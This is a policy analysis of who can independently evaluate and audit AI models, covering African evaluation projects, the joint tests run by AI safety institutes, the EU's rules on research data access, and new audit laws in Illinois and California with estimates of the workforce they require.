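Adan and colleagues offer the most careful evidence on what newcomers control once they have access. Their PAAI framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and models. Access concerns the terms on which people can use those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is good enough for its purpose and setting, and independence is whether the evaluators could publish and continue without anyone's permission.

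The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three people rated every case separately and then settled their disagreements.

| Project | What it examined | Design | Resources | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African-led | African-led | High |
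| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African-led | African-led | High |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African-led | Partly African-led | Partial |
| Uhura | GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude in six languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three translated tests in 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
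| Qhala | Flaws in OpenAI's HealthBench | African-led | None used | For the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in universities | African-led | None used | For the analysis only |
| Joint agent test | Fraud and phishing, among other risks | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Joint multilingual test | Harmful answers in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Georgia Tech and Google | Medical models' knowledge of herbal remedies | External | External | Not rated |
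| Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound scans from five countries | External | External | Not rated |

The study calls the bottom four projects "extractive collaboration", because Africans supplied labour, data or knowledge to tests that others controlled. It calls the five projects with African design but no African-controlled resources "dependent innovation". It calls the top three "constrained independence", because their teams hold at least part of both kinds of authority but lack the money or people to do more.

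Money explains only some of this. Sunbird used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, and SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. But the African hospitals were left out of the analysis because they lacked the expertise and institutional support, and because nobody had given them a role in designing the test. Expensive hardware wasn't the obstacle, since the Barcelona team ran its whole study on one consumer-grade graphics card.

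Neither of the two highest-rated teams was examining a frontier developer's product, so their ratings are less encouraging for frontier auditing than they look. Uhura did examine such products, but its position was much weaker because the team used free credits from OpenAI, several of its members worked at the company, and the providers could withdraw access. None of the twelve projects documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one.

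### Who ran the joint government tests

A shortage of money in Africa might explain these results. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of ten institutes did in the three joint tests published by the international network of AI safety institutes. The November 2024 pilot ran three benchmarks on one model. The February 2025 exercise covered ten languages and hacking, and the July 2025 one covered AI agents. The pilot's report names only the institutes that led it, from Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and all three ran models. The table covers the two later exercises.

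| Institute | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language part and ran its tests | Led the part on data leaks and fraud and ran its tests |
| United Kingdom | Led the hacking part and ran its tests | Led the hacking part and ran its tests |
| Japan | Helped to lead the language part; ran its own tests | Translated, marked and analysed |
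| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests; added measures |
| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; marked French answers | Added tasks; ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Translated, marked and analysed | Ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the work | Ran hacking tests |
| United States | Commented on the hacking analysis | Took no part |
| Canada | Translated, marked and analysed | Translated, marked and analysed |
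| Kenya | Marked and analysed Kiswahili answers | Added tasks; translated, marked and analysed |

The institutes that led probably also ran the models because a comparison across ten languages needs the same settings and scoring throughout, which is easiest to achieve by running everything in one place. In the multilingual test, Singapore's institute put more than 6,000 translated prompts through its own platform, Moonshot. It had also written the guide for human markers and built the software that calculated the scores. When one institute owns the platform, the others naturally send it their translations and tasks.

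Access to the models wasn't the obstacle, at least in that exercise. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, open-weight models that any institute with suitable computers could have run. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests.

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises, from marking Kiswahili answers to writing ten new tasks on scams, which Singapore ran. Among the institutes without a leading role, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenya's staff chose some of the questions and shared the credit for the report, but they had no documented right to repeat the test.

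Wealth doesn't fully explain this, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. Both countries may have agreed to specialise, but the published reports don't show whether they did. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, which none of the other African projects documents, but the public record shows no dedicated computing for it.

The division of work also affected quality. In the agent test, automated scorers disagreed with human markers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could readily notice bad Kiswahili scores but did not control the scoring software. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. That would make the results somewhat harder to compare, but consistent scoring is no use if it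 is systematically wrong in one language.

### What happened when European law granted access

Companies can withdraw voluntary access. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used, a year later. The European Union's Digital Services Act was supposed to make access more reliable. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as threats to elections. It covers about 25 services, each with more than 45 million EU users.

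So far, this right has produced almost nothing. National authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said in a talk that the authorities still hadn't approved any applications by 16 September (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

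There may be one exception. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch describes filing a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for granted access. So no researchers, or possibly one, had received data by September.

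Part of the delay came before anyone could apply. The detailed rules arrived in July 2025, more than two years after the Act. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* reports that 27 requests sent across all the member states in 2024 produced no meaningful data. One authority refused to consider requests that weren't in its national language.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a team of three from two Dutch universities, including the authors, sought TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot on how to carry out Article 40. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February, about 80 working days later. The application failed five of seven criteria. The team hadn't shown that its security was good enough, that it was independent of commercial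 interests, or that it needed all the data it had asked for. It also hadn't proved that its members were eligible researchers, because the documents were in the wrong language. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok's European base is in Ireland.

They write that they mistakenly treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure. It required lawyers, data protection officers and security staff, and few researchers have access to such people. The Irish regulator also handles most of the platforms, so it has a backlog of applications, and researchers must apply separately for each platform.

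Platforms make the first decision on requests for data that is already public, which is the easier route. Snurblog reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Applicants with the same legal right can therefore be treated differently, because each company interprets that right for itself.

The delay would be an even bigger problem for AI models, because a developer could replace a model before researchers had permission to examine it. The vetting took about 80 working days, while the EU's own code gives 20 as appropriate for most model evaluations. Regulators could save time by vetting an institution once and then checking only what is new in each project.

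ChatGPT will be an early test. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, so researchers can request its data from January 2027. They could use it to study how ChatGPT selects news sources, for example. Whether the law covers the rest of the chatbot is still unsettled, and access to a company's data doesn't let researchers test its unreleased models.

### Few testers or many?

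*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for keeping access narrow. It would let anyone use limited systems, require users of research systems to register, and reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations with approved purposes. The more harm a system could do, the fewer people would have unconditional access to it. This makes sense for a model without safeguards, because one careless or dishonest tester could pass on something that criminals want. Open-weight models carry this risk permanently.

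But the proposal also makes access to a system depend on evidence that it is safe. If only approved organisations can examine the system, whoever approves them controls who can produce the evidence for widening access. Independent vetting would help, though the European example shows how slow it can be.

Wide access can make finding a flaw more likely, but it also produces bad reports. Suppose 500 newcomers look for a flaw and each has only a 1% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Five experts with a 30% chance each would find it about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But if each newcomer also files two mistaken reports that take half an hour each to check, checking them all would take 500 hours. The newcomers' chance of finding the flaw will be much lower than 99% if they all copy the same tricks from the internet,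 and zero if the flaw is visible only inside the company.

The crowd is most useful when testers need only the public product and each know different things. In the Kiswahili tests, for example, models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer after a disclaimer, which a reader without the language could easily have missed, and results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. At the Stanford workshop, Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team, said that her team also brings in outside experts on particular harms because it needs that variety.

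For deeper work, Charnock and colleagues want better tools for structured access, so that letting outsiders in costs less and exposes fewer secrets. Developers would still have to decide which outsiders to trust. A newcomer who had found real flaws in open-weight models and published the method so that others could repeat it would at least have past work to show them.

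## Laws that require audits, and the supply of auditors

A newcomer with good published work still needs a developer to give them access. If a law requires audits, developers can no longer refuse everyone. Such a law also gives accounting firms, security firms and start-ups a reason to train people for the work. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass one, but the audits don't start until 2028. Most other rules are voluntary or only proposals.

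### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

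The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

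This is a compliance audit, and the auditor may not have to run the model. At AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels, the team at least queries several versions of the model. But an Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which a small AAL-1 team would hardly have time to do.

A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so skipping it once could be cheaper. Bad publicity would probably deter companies more than the fine. Developers could also avoid the law by training strong models with fewer operations, because the threshold is based on computing power rather than what a model can do.

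The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece by two founders of the AI assurance company AIQA Global, argues that the Act rules out many specialist evaluators because they have research relationships with developers. The Act doesn't go that far. It forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, which a research relationship needn't involve. METR, which takes no funding from developers, could probably qualify. The founders are right that Illinois has created no licence, exam or register for auditors. In practice, the developer will decide who is competent, and the state's attorney general can take the developer to court if the choice looks wrong.

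### California

California has made rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. The governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The law sets no deadline for the designations themselves, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as that deadline. Illinois developers may therefore have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any.

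Developers have only a weak legal incentive to use a designated organisation. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the signed law, an audit to a recognised standard is only relevant evidence. Legislators also dropped a specialist AI commission described in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version. The Government Operations Agency will write the criteria instead, with advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

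The second law will create a register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. It might well include work that METR already does, such as testing Anthropic's monitoring, if Anthropic relies on that monitoring to meet its obligations in California.

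Auditors can't examine systems they designed. They also can't assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit at the company being audited in the previous 12 months. People may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law has no waiting period.

Developers will learn little from registration about which auditors are good at the work. An applicant supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard procedure, but does not take an exam. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require competence, but California adds no test of whether an accountant understands frontier models.

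The register could also be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the version of the bill at that time would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large consultancy could easily afford that, but a four-person evaluator might have to stop auditing. The state can charge less, because the law caps fees at the cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it.

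### Connecticut, the EU and Washington

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies take part voluntarily and can use a successful assessment as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia is studying the idea, and Ohio has a bill for a voluntary licence.

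The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a requirement. Companies that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code also exempts a company that searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the obligation.

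The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026, but Congress hasn't passed it. CAISI, the department's small and understaffed testing centre, would have to write evaluation standards. A separate discussion draft from June would have CAISI license the auditors too. That draft would also override some state AI laws and protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If Congress passes a law requiring audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state can accept them in place of its own, which would save developers from hiring two sets of auditors.

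For now, the White House relies on a pledge. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and give the results to a board committee (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord adds that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That would not be an independent audit, since a rival has its own reasons to find fault or stay quiet.

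In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They will therefore choose auditors before settling the standards those auditors are supposed to apply. OpenAI already presents its November agreements with METR, Apollo and others as fulfilling the accord, so the deadline may not create much new work there.

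The table gives each rule's legal status and its description of a suitable auditor.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it demands | Who may do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | A yearly audit of each large developer | Auditors with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts; no financial interest on either side |
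| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Nothing from developers | The state must consider whether staff have "sufficient technical expertise" and whether the organisation is free of the company's control |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from 2029 | Registration by auditors | Teams that "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary"; no relationship likely to impair their objectivity |
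| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; voluntary pilot | Nothing from developers | Up to five expert-led organisations that the state selects |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Outside evaluations of signatories' models | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | An assessment of each very large developer every six months | Organisations with a federal licence |
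| White House accord | Pledge | An outside check on internal controls | An "independent external auditor" |

### How much work the rules would create

Demand for auditors can be estimated from Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, in which six people worked full-time for four months, or two person-years in total. If five developers each had four such assessments a year, the work would take 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 person-years annually, or eight full-time evaluators per developer.

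No law requires that much. One assessment a year, as in Illinois, would take a total of 10 person-years, and two, as in the FRONTIER AI Act, would take 20. Four a year would match the quarterly public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

The next table starts from the 40 person-years and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Person-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| People on each team | 1 to 11 | 7 to 73 |
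| Length of each assessment | 3 weeks to 4 months | 7 to 40 |
| Assessments per developer per year | 1 to 4 | 10 to 40 |
| Number of developers | 3 to 10 | 24 to 80 |

Doubling any of these assumptions doubles the total, so the one with the widest plausible range matters most. Here that is team size, which has ranged from one person to 11 on METR's projects. Team size and project length together determine how deep an assessment can go, and they vary widely. METR's first test of Anthropic's monitoring took three person-weeks, while Apollo plans to spend about 35 times as many person-weeks at OpenAI. The total therefore depends more on how thorough the audits are than on how many companies the law covers.

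There are probably 100 to 200 outside testers, so 40 person-years of work would occupy 20% to 40% of them. Some work for government institutes, which are unlikely to sell audits. If half of the testers work for such institutes, the same work would occupy 40% to 80% of the rest, who are already busy.

But the members of an audit team don't all have to be model specialists. If two people on a team of six are specialists and the others come from accounting, security or law, 40 person-years of auditing needs only about 13 from specialists. Five annual audits in Illinois would need about three specialist person-years. The existing field could manage that, even if each audit was as long as Apollo's pilot. It would have much more trouble with quarterly assessments of ten developers by teams of 11, which would take about 147 person-years in total.

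An annual total also doesn't show when many auditors are needed at once. Every developer that already meets the Illinois thresholds comes under the audit requirement on the same day, and five teams of six starting together would need 30 people. Under the White House's tighter deadline, six companies that each wanted a new team of six would have to find 36 people in less than four weeks, while many of the obvious candidates are already busy at Anthropic and OpenAI.

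### Where new auditors could come from

Large consultancies can add auditors fastest. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is meant to create a full-service evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and a firm of that size can reassign staff much more easily than METR can hire them. But the partnership may make Accenture a poor choice to audit Anthropic. Illinois would bar Accenture from doing so if either company had a financial interest in the other, and California would bar it if the business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture could still audit OpenAI, though OpenAI might not want to share its secrets with a partner of its closest rival.

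Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written standard, which is most of what the Illinois law requires. The founders of AIQA Global expect these firms to hire technical staff without much trouble, but to find it harder to fit expertise about AI models into formal auditing methods. Specialist evaluators test models but don't usually certify that a company followed a rule. AIQA Global is one of the start-ups hoping to fill this gap, so its founders have a commercial reason to describe it as large.

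The table divides an Illinois audit by the kind of expertise that each part seems to need.

| What the auditor has to establish | Who could do it now |
|---|---|
| The company published its safety plan and updated it every year | Any competent auditor |
| Staff followed the plan before releasing a model | Accounting and compliance firms, from records and interviews |
| Senior staff had the authority to enforce the plan | Accounting and compliance firms |
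| The company protected its unreleased model weights | Security firms |
| Tests of dangerous abilities could have found them | Model specialists |
| Safeguards work against a capable attacker or a deceptive model | Security firms and model specialists together |
| Public statements about catastrophic risk weren't misleading | Compliance firms for what the records show; model specialists for whether the evidence is good |

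As the last row shows, the audit covers a whole section of the Illinois Act, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company states that its new model can't help a beginner make a pathogen, an accountant can confirm that the company ran a test and that the model failed it. But only someone who understands elicitation can tell whether the test was good enough to support the statement. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor would also have to judge what the company should have known.

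Accounting firms don't need to employ such people permanently, because the Act also accepts experience of contracting them. A firm could run the audit, sign the report and hire two METR or Apollo researchers for the technical parts. This would be a sensible use of scarce people, but it could make the field look larger than it is if, for example, ten audit firms offered the service and all relied on the same 20 specialists.

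Training more specialists takes up current specialists' time. If each trainee takes a fifth of an expert's time for a year (an invented figure), training 40 people would take eight person-years of expert time, more than twice the specialist time that five annual Illinois audits would need. Courses can't replace practice on a developer's internal evidence.

Compulsory audits could provide some of that practice. If five audits a year each included two junior people, ten newcomers a year would work inside a developer, and some could later lead teams. The right to see documents might increase the usable supply of auditors sooner, because experienced evaluators who now wait for an invitation could start work without more training.

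### Whether a mandate creates a profession

Supporters of compulsory audits often argue that demand will produce the auditors. The AIQA Global founders cite three precedents from American history. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Decades later, in 1894, an insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products that were burning down buildings. After the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, a profession grew up around auditing companies' accounts.

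The first two are weak evidence for a mandate, because in both cases private organisations developed the measurements for their own commercial reasons. They suggest that insurers or customers might create demand for AI audits without any law. The Securities Acts fit the argument better, although there were already accountants in 1933 who knew how to examine a company's books.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is closer to the Illinois law, because it extended outside audits from companies' accounts to the internal controls behind them. The first large companies had to comply in late 2004, a little over two years after the Act passed. Illinois has allowed less time. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that roughly a year and a half remained to build up the expertise when lawmakers approved the bill, and by early December 2026, 13 months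 remained.

Sarbanes-Oxley also had an established profession to draw on. By 2002, American companies had been filing audited accounts under the Securities Acts for almost 70 years. Their auditors had exams, licences, professional standards and large firms, and had to adapt methods they already used. AI auditors would have to develop most of this in 13 months. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore supports only the narrower claim that a mandate can quickly redirect an existing profession. Accounting and security firms might respond as quickly to the Illinois law where the work resembles what they already do, but the precedent gives little reason to expect enough new model specialists by 2028.

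Governments can also delay the supply of auditors by approving them slowly. European regulators were slow to vet researchers who wanted platform data, and California could have similar delays if the agency that designates verification organisations can't hire people who understand the work.

### The risk of checklist audits

If a law requires audits before there are enough specialists, auditors may check only what is easy to check. The Illinois Act makes this tempting, because much of the audit compares a company's conduct with the company's own plan, which can be vague. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out that in their current safety frameworks, OpenAI promises outside evaluations "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise them "as appropriate".

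Suppose a company with such a plan decides that outside testing isn't feasible before a launch. The auditor finds a signed record of the decision and reports that the company complied. The report would be accurate, but nobody outside the company would have tested the model. A weak test of the model's hacking ability could also count as compliance if the plan requires a test but doesn't specify a computing budget.

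A report like this can do harm if customers and politicians take it as evidence that the model is safe. It could also weaken the case for better audits, since the company can say it has already been audited. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without sound institutions behind them leave oversight open to industry capture.

Checklist audits can still catch some serious failures. An auditor with unredacted documents could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, left half its internal agents unmonitored, or gave the public a more comforting figure than its own staff believed. Finding these failures requires little knowledge of machine learning. Waiting for enough specialists before requiring audits can also prolong the shortage, because firms have little reason to train people for audits that nobody has to buy.

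It seems better to start with the audits people can do now, provided the reports state what they leave out. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. California will require registered auditors to list anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access, but the auditors have to give that report only to the company. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the company must publish this description with any redactions, so a reader should be able to see whether anyone tested the model.

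The Illinois reports must also name everyone who worked on the audit. Developers may redact only what they need to for reasons such as trade secrets, security or compliance with other laws, and those reasons wouldn't normally cover a list of names. If the names stay in, anyone can compare the reports in 2028 and count the different people who did the work.
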